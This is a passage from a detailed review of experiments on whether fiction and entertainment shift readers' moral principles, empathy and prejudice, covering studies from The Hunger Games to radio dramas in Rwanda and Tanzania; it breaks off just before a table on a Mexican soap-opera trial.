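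Violent images alone are unlikely to explain the change. In the second experiment, some students watched car crashes and fistfights from the *Fast and Furious* films. Jones and Paris report in Good Authority, a political science website, that these students did not become significantly more tolerant of political violence. Few people seem to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since only two of the 973 participants guessed a hypothesis and another 52 came close.

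The results of the third experiment are less clear. Some students saw news reports about violent protests in Thailand. *The Hunger Games* group rated violent protest at 30, the news group at 23 and the control group, which saw no media, at 25. Only the difference between the fiction and news groups was statistically significant, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to reach significance. The five-point gap between the fiction and control groups is close to the pooled result, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm it. But it doesn't strongly support the idea that fiction moves people more than news does, because part of the difference comes from the news group's ratings being slightly lower than the control group's.

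These readers may have changed their minds about whether violence works, rather than changing their principles. Jones and Paris asked about this in the third experiment. Students who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated the effectiveness of violent action at 41 out of 100, which was not reliably different from the control group's 38. The news group rated it at 33. Beliefs about effectiveness could therefore explain why the fiction and news groups differed, since the Thai protests had no clear resolution, but they don't explain well why the fiction group differed from the control group, which had no story.

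It is harder to rule out that participants had different governments in mind, because the question didn't specify what the unjust government had done. People who had just watched soldiers whip a boy and government planes bomb a hospital probably imagined something worse than the control group did. Someone who has always thought that armed rebellion is justified against murderers but not against crooks would then give a higher rating without changing any principle. The story group's trust in politicians did not fall (39 against 37 in the control group), so they do not seem to have decided that their own leaders were like the ones in the story. Describing the same government to everyone would have helped to show whether participants' principles had changed.

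### Refusing to imagine that wrong is right

*The Hunger Games* gives its readers reasons to accept violence. When a story only declares that a terrible act is right, readers tend to refuse to accept it, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. David Hume noticed in 1757 that readers of old books tolerate outdated beliefs about nature much more easily than outdated morals. In a modern example by Kendall Walton, a narrator announces that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers accept that Giselda killed her baby, but not that she was right, even within the story, and they usually conclude that the narrator is a monster.

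Philosophers disagree about why. Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that readers could imagine such a world but are unwilling to, because they suspect the author wants them to adopt the same view of the real world. Brian Weatherson argued in 2004 that authors can decide the basic facts of a story but not what follows from them. In his example, a couple stop their car on a motorway to argue and cause a traffic jam, and another driver shoots them. The narrator approves because the couple should have argued somewhere else. Nothing in the events makes the killing right, so the narrator's approval can't make it right either. Stephen Yablo pointed out that readers also resist some claims that aren't moral. They won't accept that a five-pointed maple leaf is oval just because a character says it is.

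If Gendler's explanation is right, resistance protects readers from being influenced, but only when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. If Weatherson's is right, resistance offers no such protection, because an author who wants readers to approve of a killing only has to supply facts that would justify it, which a competent thriller writer can do in a chapter.

Experiments confirm that ordinary readers feel this resistance. The psychologists Jennifer Barnes and Jessica Black found that people had more trouble imagining worlds where plainly wrong acts were right than worlds with unlikely facts, and that some people resist much more than others. Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada (2014) showed that readers more easily accept that a shocking act is right within a story if its genre, such as Aztec myth, leads them to expect such things.

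However, these experiments measure what people can or will imagine, and do not test whether resistance protects their real attitudes. There is good reason to doubt that it protects them much, because readers seldom check the factual claims in fiction, as the research on acceptance by default found. Many readers will object if a novel's narrator says that locking up psychiatric patients is right. But if the plot shows one patient after another becoming violent, readers may absorb a false belief about patients and reach the same conclusion themselves, using a principle they already held. *Our House of Cards* recounts that Mulligan and Habel found a similar effect with *Wag the Dog*, a film in which a president fakes a war to distract voters from a scandal. People who watched it were more likely to believe that real presidents had done this and would do it in future. Anyone who believes that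 has a new reason to condemn a president's decision to go to war.

Imaginative resistance therefore probably stops crude attempts to present wrong as right and leaves the more skilful ones alone.

### Which beings count

The experiment that comes closest to showing a change of principle concerns animals. In *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare*, Małecki, Pawłowski and Sorokowski (2016) worked with the bestselling Polish crime writer Marek Krajewski, who agreed to add to his next novel a scene in which people exploit and abuse a monkey. Four weeks before publication, Krajewski invited his Facebook followers to read an extract and take a quiz to win the book. The 1,833 people who joined did not know they were in an experiment. Of these, 921, chosen at random, received the monkey scene, and the other 912 received a passage of about the same length (roughly 940 words)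 in which a stranger asks the hero to take on a case.

Everyone then answered 53 questions, supposedly about the personality and outlook of Krajewski's readers. Seven were about animals, and their total score could range from 7 to 49. Readers of the monkey scene averaged 33.2 and the others 31.7. The difference of 1.5 points is about 0.22 SD, and less than half the gap between pet owners and other participants (34.2 against 30.7). The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the reader's sex or on having a pet.

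This result is interesting because the questions were so far from the story. The scene contained no information about whaling or medical research, but readers were asked whether whaling should stop even if jobs were lost, and whether animal suffering is "an acceptable price for inventing drugs for humans". The questionnaire also included a general principle, "Human needs should always come before the needs of animals". Readers can't have changed their answers because they had learned new facts about whales. They may have begun to give more weight to the suffering of any animal, which would be a change in their principles. Empathy with the monkey may have contributed.

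But Małecki and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may just have brought animals to mind. If so, the monkey reminded readers of their existing concern for animals without increasing it, as Tamborini's model describes. Readers answered the questions immediately after the extract, when a reminder would have been strongest. The researchers also compared only total scores (with and without a question about rights for apes), so the shift may have been larger for some statements than for the one about human needs.

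Not every story about cruelty would necessarily work. The people who abused the monkey were unpleasant characters, and the researchers warn that the same acts by likeable heroes might not have had the same effect, as one would expect from Raney's theory. They also doubt that a story about an insect would have worked as well as one about a monkey.

Małecki and colleagues also raise a philosophical objection to their own result, that one fictional monkey is hardly a good reason to change one's mind about real whales. But a single case can sometimes be a reason to revise a principle. A reader who has always said that human needs come first may find that she can't accept this when an animal is tortured for people's amusement. John Rawls thought that people reason about ethics in this way, adjusting their principles and their judgements of cases to fit each other. This takes some reflection, which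 a gripping story may not prompt.

Moving films may lead viewers to think more deeply about the political or moral issues they raise. Dolan (2025), in *Feeling moved by a film may prompt people to reflect and engage*, reports this finding from a study of German television evenings built around a drama about such an issue. With children, talking about a story may matter as much as the story itself. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, a review, treats critical discussion with other children as a way of learning from fiction distinct from picking up a moral or imagining what characters feel.

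### Do stories make people more moral in general?

The experiments offer little support for the broader claim, made by philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum, that fiction can improve a reader's moral sensibility as a whole.

*Reading Fictional Narratives to Improve Social and Moral Cognition* tested whether it helps to tell a story from inside a character's head. Participants read "The Closing Door", a story of about 3,000 words by Rose Tremain about a widow who sends her ten-year-old daughter to boarding school. One group read a version narrated by the widow, another read the original, which is in the third person but reveals her thoughts, and a third read a version that describes her only from the outside. The first experiment had 258 participants. For the second, which had 262, the researchers made the outside version more distant.

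The researchers chose indirect tests of morality, so that participants couldn't simply present themselves as good people. In one, participants completed word fragments such as "_ind", which can become "kind" or "mind". In another, they saw a picture of a good or bad deed for a tenth of a second and then judged whether a Chinese character looked pleasant. A third measured how readily they associated themselves with words like "honest" and "deceptive". The three versions of the story produced no significant differences on any of these tests in either experiment or in the two combined. The researchers also found no sign of an indirect effect through transportation or identification.

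This last result is limited evidence about transportation because the versions were about equally absorbing, with averages of 58.1, 56.3 and 56.6 on a scale from 12 to 84 in the first experiment. Any indirect effect of point of view through absorption would therefore have been close to zero, even if absorption strongly affects moral thinking. The experiments show that point of view made no measurable difference, but they leave open whether the story itself had an effect, because every participant read some version of it.

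*The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition*, by Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, compared fiction with other kinds of text in two experiments. In the first, 340 people read a short piece of fiction, a true story or a factual text, all about grief, and the groups did not differ in moral or social cognition afterwards. In the second, 104 people read a whole book over seven days, and changes in moral and social cognition still did not differ between groups, either at the end of the week or a week later. With about 35 people in each group, the second experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

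Studies that ask for moral judgements directly have also had mixed results. Wimmer and colleagues describe three experiments by Kidd and Castano (2019) in which people read literary fiction, popular fiction or, in two of the experiments, nothing. The literary readers made more moral judgements in one experiment and fewer in another, and the remaining experiment found no difference.

These null results do not contradict the findings about monkeys and rebellion. Where researchers have found that a single story affects moral judgement, the effect is on matters the story brings up. Małecki and colleagues asked about animals after a story about one, and Jones and Paris asked about uprisings after a story about one. A story about a boarding school gives readers no particular reason to associate themselves with honesty.

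## Fiction, empathy and attitudes to other groups

When people say that fiction makes its readers better, they often mean that it makes them more empathic. They may mean that readers become more skilled at working out what others think and feel, that they care more about other people, or that they become less prejudiced against a particular group, such as Muslims or immigrants. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the other two, because a con artist can understand people well without caring about them, and many kind people are prejudiced.

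### Reading other minds

Psychologists call this skill theory of mind, or mentalising. In the test they use most in research on fiction, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people see 36 photographs showing only a person's eyes and pick one of four words for each. For one photograph, the choices are "irritated", "comforting", "bored" and "playful", and the right answer is "playful".

In *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, Kidd and Castano (2013) reported that people did better on theory-of-mind tests after reading a short piece of literary fiction. They reasoned that literary characters are complicated, so readers have to infer what they think and feel, whereas characters in popular fiction behave much as readers expect. In five online experiments, some people read prize-winning or classic authors such as Alice Munro and Anton Chekhov. Others read popular fiction, such as the opening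 of *Gone Girl*, magazine articles, or nothing. The articles were about potatoes, bamboo and the world's most common bird, because Kidd and Castano wanted nonfiction that wasn't mainly about people. Comparing fiction with these articles therefore can't show that it does more than a true story about people would.

Readers of literary fiction were better at recognising emotions in all five experiments. On the eyes test, their advantage over readers of popular fiction was about 0.5 SD in two experiments with roughly 70 participants each, and about a third of an SD (1.25 points out of 36) in the largest experiment, which had 356. Absorption doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since readers' transportation scores did not predict how well they did.

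Other psychologists, including Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), had doubts. In *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind*, they argued that adults have practised reading emotions all their lives, so a few more pages of practice should hardly matter. They also noted that three of the four original comparisons between literary and popular fiction had *p*-values close to the usual significance threshold of .05. If an effect is real, most significant results should fall well below that threshold. Results close to it are common when there is no effect and researchers report only the analyses that gave significant results.

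Most attempts to repeat the result failed. Panero and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reading a Single Passage of Literary Fiction Really Improve Theory of Mind?*, combined data from three research groups and 792 people. Literary fiction had no significant advantage over popular fiction, nonfiction or no reading. Samur, Tops and Koole (2018), in *Does a Single Session of Reading Literary Fiction Prime Enhanced Mentalising Performance?*, found no effect in any of four experiments with 1,006 people in total. The original study was also one of 21 from *Nature* and *Science* that Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments*. They reproduced 13, but not this one, even after a second round of data collection. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*, an annotated reprint of the paper for students, now carries a note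 about the failure.

Kidd and Castano objected that Panero and colleagues had included people who never properly read the texts. When they reanalysed the data without these people, readers of literary fiction scored higher than readers of popular fiction. But Panero and colleagues replied in *No Support for the Claim* (2017) that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern of results.

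Whether a study finds an effect can depend heavily on which participants it excludes. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists four failures, one success, and one mixed result from Kidd and Castano themselves. The success and one of the failures are the same experiment, analysed in two ways. In the successful analysis, van Kuijk and colleagues followed Kidd and Castano in excluding people who averaged less than 30 seconds per page. This left 393 people, and readers of literary fiction scored 1.46 points higher on the eyes test. In an earlier Dutch article, the team had excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page, made some smaller changes to the rules, and found no effect. They think the stricter rule is arguably better, since someone who skips a page hasn't read the story.

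Studies consistently find that people who recognise more authors' names, a sign that they have read a lot, do better on the eyes test. Years of reading may have made them better at reading others, or people who are already good at this may enjoy novels more. Vocabulary may also explain the link, because people need to know the words they are choosing between on the test. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) pooled 114 studies of how much fiction people have read in their lives. The correlation was .43 with verbal ability but only .11 with empathy and .09 with mentalising.

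### What the pooled experiments show

A single experiment can easily miss a small effect, so the failed replications don't settle whether fiction has one. *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2018) combined 14 studies that randomly assigned people to read fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Fiction readers scored 0.15 SD higher on tests and questionnaires about understanding or sharing other people's feelings (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.29). With an effect of this size, about 56% of fiction readers would score above the comparison group's median.

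The result was only just statistically significant, and leaving out any one of four studies made it non-significant. For the eyes test alone, the estimate was 0.13 SD, with an interval that included zero. Dodell-Feder and Tamir calculated that an experiment would need 551 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD. Panero and colleagues had about 200 per group. Their failure to find an effect is good evidence against one of 0.5 SD, but they would probably have missed one of 0.15 SD.

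Quinlan and colleagues (2022) examined the *p*-values in 13 published studies, eight of which were also in Dodell-Feder and Tamir's analysis. According to Wimmer and colleagues, the pattern suggested a real effect, but the studies had too little statistical power for this conclusion to be robust.

The newer meta-analysis in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* is much larger, with 70 experiments and more than 11,000 participants. The overall effect was 0.14 SD (0.06 to 0.21). Three of its outcomes roughly correspond to the three claims about empathy.

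| Claim | Outcome measured | Effect of reading fiction (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Mentalising | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Concern | Empathy | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Prejudice | Judgements of other groups | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |

The three estimates are almost the same, but the one for prejudice is too uncertain to rule out no effect, or even a small harmful one. The row for empathy is also a poor guide to concern for others. Wimmer and colleagues counted the eyes test as a measure of empathy because it tests whether people can recognise emotions, whereas most researchers count it as a measure of mentalising. People can recognise that someone is sad without caring about them.

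The true effects may be smaller than those in the table. Across all outcomes, fiction had an effect of 0.23 SD compared with reading nothing but only 0.10 SD compared with reading nonfiction, which is the fairer test of whether fiction itself matters. Published experiments averaged 0.18 SD and unpublished ones 0.04 SD, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, the average for published work is too high.

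Longer texts did not have larger effects. If readers were practising a skill, a novel should do more than a short story, so Wimmer and colleagues suggest that reading may only activate abilities people already have. But most of the texts were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, and we can't learn much about the effects of decades of reading from an experiment with one short story.

### Does absorption make readers care more?

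An average effect close to zero could result from opposite changes in different readers. Matthijs Bal and Martijn Veltkamp tested this in *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?* (2013). In two experiments, Dutch students read either newspaper articles or fiction, which was a Sherlock Holmes story in the first experiment and a chapter of José Saramago's novel *Blindness* in the second. The students rated their own empathy before reading, straight afterwards and a week later.

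In the first experiment, students who were highly absorbed in the Sherlock Holmes story became more empathic after a week, while those who were not absorbed became less empathic. In the second, unabsorbed readers again became less empathic, but absorbed readers did not become more so. Newspaper readers showed neither pattern. One comparison from this paper, at −0.55 SD, is the most negative of the 53 that Dodell-Feder and Tamir pooled. Making people read a novel that bores them may therefore do some harm, even when schools assign it to teach empathy.

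Bal and Veltkamp did not control who became absorbed, so absorbed students may have differed from the others in other ways. The experiments were small, and empathy rose among absorbed readers in only one of them, though this is the result that matters most to fiction's defenders.

Absorption also seems to matter for concern but not for skill. In the replication by van Kuijk and colleagues, people were more absorbed in the literary stories than in the popular ones, but the correlation between absorption and scores on the eyes test was only .02. Concern and skill may depend on different processes. But the studies of concern rely on self-ratings, and people who like to describe themselves as deeply moved by a story may also like to describe themselves as caring. The eyes test is less open to this problem because it has right and wrong answers.

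### Prejudice against a particular group

In *The Greatest Magic of Harry Potter* (2015), Loris Vezzali and colleagues tested whether reading about prejudice against a fictional group could improve attitudes to a real one. The Harry Potter books contain no immigrants, but some of their villains despise witches and wizards whose parents had no magic. In Italy, 34 ten- and eleven-year-olds met in small groups once a week for six weeks to read and discuss passages from the books. Some groups read passages about this prejudice, and others read unrelated ones, such as Harry buying his first wand. A week after the last meeting, the children who had read about prejudice had better attitudes to immigrants, but only if they identified with Harry.

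The result is interesting because the children had to apply a lesson about imaginary people to real ones, but the evidence is weak. With 17 children in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is far larger than most effects of stories, and only some of the children improved. The discussions may also have mattered more than the reading. Vezzali and colleagues found similar patterns in surveys of older students about gay people and refugees, but this may be because tolerant students like Harry Potter more.

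In *Entertainment-Education Effectively Reduces Prejudice* (2018), Sohad Murrar and Markus Brauer had white participants watch episodes of either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a Canadian comedy about Muslims in a small town, or *Friends*, which has a white cast. Those who watched *Little Mosque on the Prairie* were less prejudiced against Arabs and Muslims afterwards, and the difference remained four weeks later. It appeared both in questionnaires and in an implicit test, which is harder to fake because participants don't state their opinions. Prejudice fell more among participants who identified more with the Muslim characters.

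*Friends* was a better comparison than no programme at all, because it is also a likeable comedy about a group of acquaintances. But the experiment doesn't show that absorption was responsible for the effect, because viewers also learned that Muslims in a small town have ordinary worries. Stories designed to reduce stigma tend to have larger effects than fiction in general, which has a pooled effect of 0.14 SD, probably because they are about the group in question.

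Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested personal stories on a much larger scale in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The first of three experiments was about immigrants living in the country without permission. Some canvassers only gave arguments. Others gave the same arguments, exchanged stories with the voter, and listened without passing judgement.

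Canvassers' arguments alone had no effect on voters, but conversations that included stories reduced prejudice and opposition to inclusive policies by 0.08 standard deviations (SD), and the effect lasted at least four months. In two further experiments about transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04 SD. A shift of 0.08 SD would put about 53% of these voters above the comparison group's median, up from 50%. This change is small, but it followed a single conversation at home that the voters had not sought.

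Because the two kinds of conversation were otherwise the same, this experiment isolates the effect of exchanging stories better than most laboratory studies do. But the stories were true, and voters told their own as well as listening to the canvasser's. Being heard by a stranger may make people less defensive, and readers of a novel don't have that experience. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, a later paper by Kalla and Broockman, found that hearing about the experiences of someone from the group reduced prejudice more consistently than being asked to recall a similar experience of one's own, which supports a larger role for listening.

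In all these experiments, the researchers chose stories they expected to reduce prejudice. The philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend argued in 2022 that such experiments show that fiction can reduce prejudice, but don't rule out that it also increases it. They added that harmful effects may well be more likely. Researchers have not looked very hard for harm. In the meta-analysis by Wimmer and colleagues, which Friend co-wrote, only about a fifth of the results concerned any undesirable way of thinking, such as prejudice.

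### The case against empathy

Even if stories increase empathy, this may not be good. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that feeling what another person feels is a poor guide to right and wrong. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which illuminates one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. Empathy is also biased, since people feel it more easily for someone attractive or similar to themselves.

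One of his examples is an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make her last years more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. Imagining her feelings made participants more willing to help her, even though this was unfair to the other children, whose stories they had not heard.

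Bloom also argues that empathy for victims can turn into hatred of the people who seem to threaten them. "Murder at the Mall" could have this effect, since a reader who feels for Katie has a reason to fear psychiatric patients. However, Green and Brock did not measure empathy. The film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) is a historical example. It encourages viewers to feel for white women in danger and presents the Ku Klux Klan as their rescuers. The economist Desmond Ang found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply in American counties when the film arrived there.

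Bloom's objection in *Against Empathy* is narrower than the title suggests. He objects to sharing other people's pain, but he has no objection to understanding them, and he favours compassion, by which he means caring about them without that sharing. If fiction makes readers better at understanding others or more concerned about them, most of his argument doesn't apply.

But people's concern for others can also favour their own group. In *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization* (2020), Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland found that Americans who scored higher on a questionnaire about concern for others were more hostile to the opposing party, relative to their own. In an experiment, they were also more biased towards their own side when judging a political dispute. The study measured people's general tendency to feel concern, but did not test whether increasing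 it makes them more hostile.

A better reply to Bloom is that a story can direct sympathy towards someone whom readers would otherwise ignore. In 1997, Batson and colleagues had students listen to an interview with a convicted murderer. Those told to imagine his feelings had a better opinion of murderers in general one to two weeks later, although the effect was barely visible immediately afterwards. The results from *Little Mosque on the Prairie* and the doorstep conversations also fit this reply. However, this reply means accepting Bloom's main point, that people feel sympathy for whoever has their attention. Whether a story makes readers more or less fair then depends on which characters the author chooses and who is harmed for those characters' benefit.

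In *Empathy and the Novel* (2007), the literary scholar Suzanne Keen accepts that novels make people feel for characters but finds little evidence that these feelings lead them to help anyone. She suggests that readers may feel so freely for characters because characters can't ask them for anything. Wimmer and colleagues report that the philosopher Gregory Currie has raised the possibility that feeling for characters makes readers behave less well. People sometimes behave worse after a good deed, as if they had earned the right to, and feeling for a character might seem like a good deed.

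Evidence about helping is scarce. Only one of the 53 results that Dodell-Feder and Tamir pooled was a measure of helping. They also point to experiments by Dan Johnson, who found in 2012 that people who were more absorbed in a story were more likely to help when a researcher dropped some pens. But the more absorbed readers may have been more helpful to begin with, and picking up pens takes almost no effort.

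Another experiment by Batson and colleagues, published in 2002, was a more demanding test. Students heard an interview with a man who was addicted to heroin and had gone to prison for dealing. Those told to imagine his feelings recommended giving more student funds to an agency for people with addictions, although the agency would not help the man himself. This is evidence that feeling for one person can lead to action on behalf of a group. But the students heard about the agency straight after the interview and were allocating other people's money, whereas someone who finishes a novel about addiction usually has to find an agency and donate their own.

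## How large the effects are, from laboratory to national broadcast

The experiments described so far found effects ranging from none to more than half a standard deviation. The size depends on the story, the audience and the question, so a single experiment is a poor guide to how large the effect usually is.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to estimate an average effect. It combines 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 people in 12 countries, although about three-quarters of the papers came from the United States. The stories were all films, television programmes, radio dramas or podcasts, so the results don't apply directly to written stories.

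In 63 of the comparisons, the comparison group received no message or an unrelated placebo. Stories moved attitudes by 0.276 SD, beliefs by 0.316, intentions by 0.299 and behaviour by 0.21. The average across all outcomes was 0.236 SD (95% confidence interval 0.139 to 0.332), which would put about 59% of the story group above the comparison group's median. The effect on perceived social norms was 0.058 SD (−0.185 to 0.301), but only eight studies measured it. When attitudes changed, it was usually on the issue in the story, and few experiments found a shift in people's broader values.

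Rahmani and colleagues found little sign that disappointing results were missing from their sample. Journals tend to publish small studies only when the results are striking, which would make small studies show larger effects than big ones, but here they did not. However, the average was probably inflated by how the team handled studies that had no clear prediction, because they counted an effect in either direction as positive. A film with no influence will still produce small differences by chance, some up and some down, and counting them all as positive turns an average of zero into an apparent effect.

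An earlier analysis reported larger effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, gave their results as correlations, which were .17 for beliefs and intentions and .19 for attitudes. With two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to standard deviations as follows:

*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

A correlation of .17 is about 0.35 SD, and .19 about 0.39 SD. The correlation for behaviour was higher, at .23, but only five studies with 978 people measured it. The medium made no difference to the effect size, which gives some reason to expect similar results from written stories. The newer average may be lower because it includes more field trials, many of them in Africa and Asia.

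The search by Rahmani and colleagues ended in 2020. A later review of health stories, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025), searched up to January 2024 and found 39 controlled studies. It also reported small to moderate effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with the largest effects on knowledge and on people's confidence that they can act.

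### Outside the laboratory

The average effect was 0.322 SD in laboratory experiments and 0.276 SD online, but only 0.112 SD in field experiments, with an interval that included zero (−0.080 to 0.303). People in a laboratory usually watch to the end without interruption, whereas people at home or in a village hall may be cooking or chatting. Many field researchers also average over everyone they invited, including those who never turned up. If a drama moves its viewers by 0.2 SD but only half the people invited watch it, the average effect of the invitation is about 0.1 SD.

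Field and laboratory researchers also tend to use different stories, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. Wilke, Green and Tan (2022), cited by Rahmani and colleagues, provide better evidence that setting matters, because they found that the same story had a stronger effect in a laboratory-like setting than in the field. An earlier review by Shen and Han found larger effects in field studies. But Doré and colleagues point out that most of the studies in that review were observational, and people who choose to watch a programme may already agree with it. A story's effect in ordinary life is probably closer to 0.112 SD than to 0.322 SD.

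Stories had larger effects on prejudice and stigma than on other outcomes, although the evidence for this difference was weak (*p* < .10). Part of the difference may come from the setting, because almost all the studies of prejudice used existing entertainment, which researchers mostly test in laboratories.

Stories made to entertain had almost the same average effect (0.241 SD) as stories made to teach (0.233 SD). But researchers tested more of the teaching stories in the field, where effects are smaller, so teaching stories might do better if both kinds were tested in the same settings. Researchers who study an existing film can also choose questions that suit its plot, whereas those who commission a drama about vaccination have to ask about vaccination. Either way, a story can influence its audience even if nobody designed it to.

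### Compared with a plain message

Viewers of a drama about cervical cancer can learn that a test exists, what it detects and where to get one. If the comparison group receives no message, the drama's measured effect includes the effect of this information. To find out what the story form adds, researchers have to give the comparison group the same information in another form, such as a documentary or a talk.

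Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons of this kind. The table sets them beside the results against no message or a placebo.

| Outcome | Story compared with no message or a placebo (SD) | Story compared with the same content in non-narrative form (SD, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
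| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |

For beliefs, the story's advantage almost disappears, as one would expect if both groups learned the same facts. It also shrinks for intentions and behaviour. The overall estimate hardly changes, but it depends heavily on the very uncertain figure for attitudes. None of the differences in the right-hand column is statistically significant. The data are consistent both with the story form adding nothing and with it adding as much as the whole effect of a typical story.

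If stories persuade by reducing objections, as some theories hold, they should be clearly more persuasive than plain messages, and in these experiments they were not. But many of the experiments concern health, and few people object to detecting cancer early. A fairer test would use a message that the audience dislikes. The doorstep experiment about immigrants came closer to this. Arguments alone had no effect in that experiment, while conversations with stories had a small one.

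### Whether people choose stories

A story that is no more persuasive than a leaflet may still have more total influence, because it may reach more people. Suppose a leaflet and a television drama both move people by 0.1 SD, but 2% of a town reads the leaflet and 20% watches the drama. The drama then has ten times as much influence on the town. It may also reach people who would never pick up the leaflet because they disagree with it.

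Rahmani and colleagues suggest that this could be the main advantage of stories. People do seem to enjoy them more. In a study by Moran and colleagues (2013), viewers found a narrative film about detecting cervical cancer more interesting and enjoyable than an instructional one. But people who enjoy a film a researcher shows them might not choose to watch it at home. The idea remains untested because none of the experiments that compared stories with plain messages let people decide whether to watch.

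A realistic test would have to let people choose something unrelated, such as sport. At home, a drama about cancer competes with other dramas more than with leaflets, and its message may put some viewers off watching.

### A year of radio in Rwanda

Serial dramas let researchers study stories that people follow for months, often together with their neighbours. Governments and charities widely use these dramas to promote health or reduce conflict, an approach called edutainment.

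During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, one radio station encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority. Ten years later, an organisation called LaBenevolencija produced *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two fictional communities that come into conflict over land and government favours. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck tested the programme *New Dawn* in 12 communities, with 40 adults in each. She paired similar communities and randomly chose one from each pair to hear it, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Participants gathered once a month for a year and listened to four 20-minute episodes at each session.

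The programme did not persuade its listeners of the beliefs it was designed to teach. They were no more likely than the other participants to think that mass violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it, and they were slightly less likely to think that people can recover from trauma. Most of them had lived through the genocide and could compare the script with their own experience. One participant recalled that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

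However, listeners were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about traumatic experiences. Paluck estimates that someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have about a 40% chance after a year of *New Dawn*.

Their behaviour also changed. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and tapes of the programme, and quietly noted how people decided to share them. In the communities that had followed the health drama, someone usually proposed handing the stereo to the local authorities and everyone else agreed. The researchers counted seven dissenting opinions across the six *New Dawn* communities and one across the other six. The numbers are small, but the stereo was valuable and the participants thought the study was over, so they had little reason to perform for the researchers.

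Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived social norms but not personal beliefs. That conclusion depends on how one classifies the questions. The statement that people should "keep quiet" when they object to someone's words or actions concerns the listener's own view of what is right. The statement most clearly about other people was "There is mistrust in my community", and agreement with it did not change. In group discussions, though, *New Dawn* listeners more often described marriage between ethnic groups as an example that could change the attitudes of families and neighbours. The safest interpretation is that the drama changed what listeners thought people should do, but not their views about the causes of violence.

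This interpretation also makes the Rwanda findings easier to reconcile with a later trial in Tanzania, where attitudes changed more than perceived norms. Green, Groves and colleagues (2023), in *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage*, invited people in some villages to hear a two-hour drama about a girl facing a forced marriage, and people in other villages to hear a placebo programme. They interviewed about 1,200 people beforehand and again two weeks later. Support for forced marriage was 9 percentage points lower in the villages that heard the drama. The share of people who thought their neighbours supported it was 6 points lower, a difference that was only marginally significant. Of these two effects, only the lower support for forced marriage was still present 15 months later.

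### Heard alone or heard together

The Tanzanian villagers also misjudged one another's views. Green and colleagues described a forced marriage to people in the comparison villages and asked their opinion of it. 15% approved, but 43% thought that others in their community would accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a practice but believe that most others support it.

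A story could change behaviour in such a village without changing anyone's own opinion. A woman may think it is wrong for a man to beat his wife but believe that her neighbours see it as a private matter. If she listens alone to a drama about domestic violence, she learns nothing about her neighbours, but if it plays over a loudspeaker in the square, she knows that they have heard it too and that they know she has. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. She may then expect support if she calls the police.

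In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2018) tested this idea in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people. The story was a soap opera, just under an hour long, about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The town's loudspeaker broadcast it once, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some neighbourhoods. Arias invited randomly chosen households within the loudspeaker's range to a communal listening session. Randomly chosen households outside that range received the drama on a CD, presented as an exclusive preview. Interviewers questioned 340 people in 200 households over the following days.

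The table compares each group with households that were out of range and received no CD.

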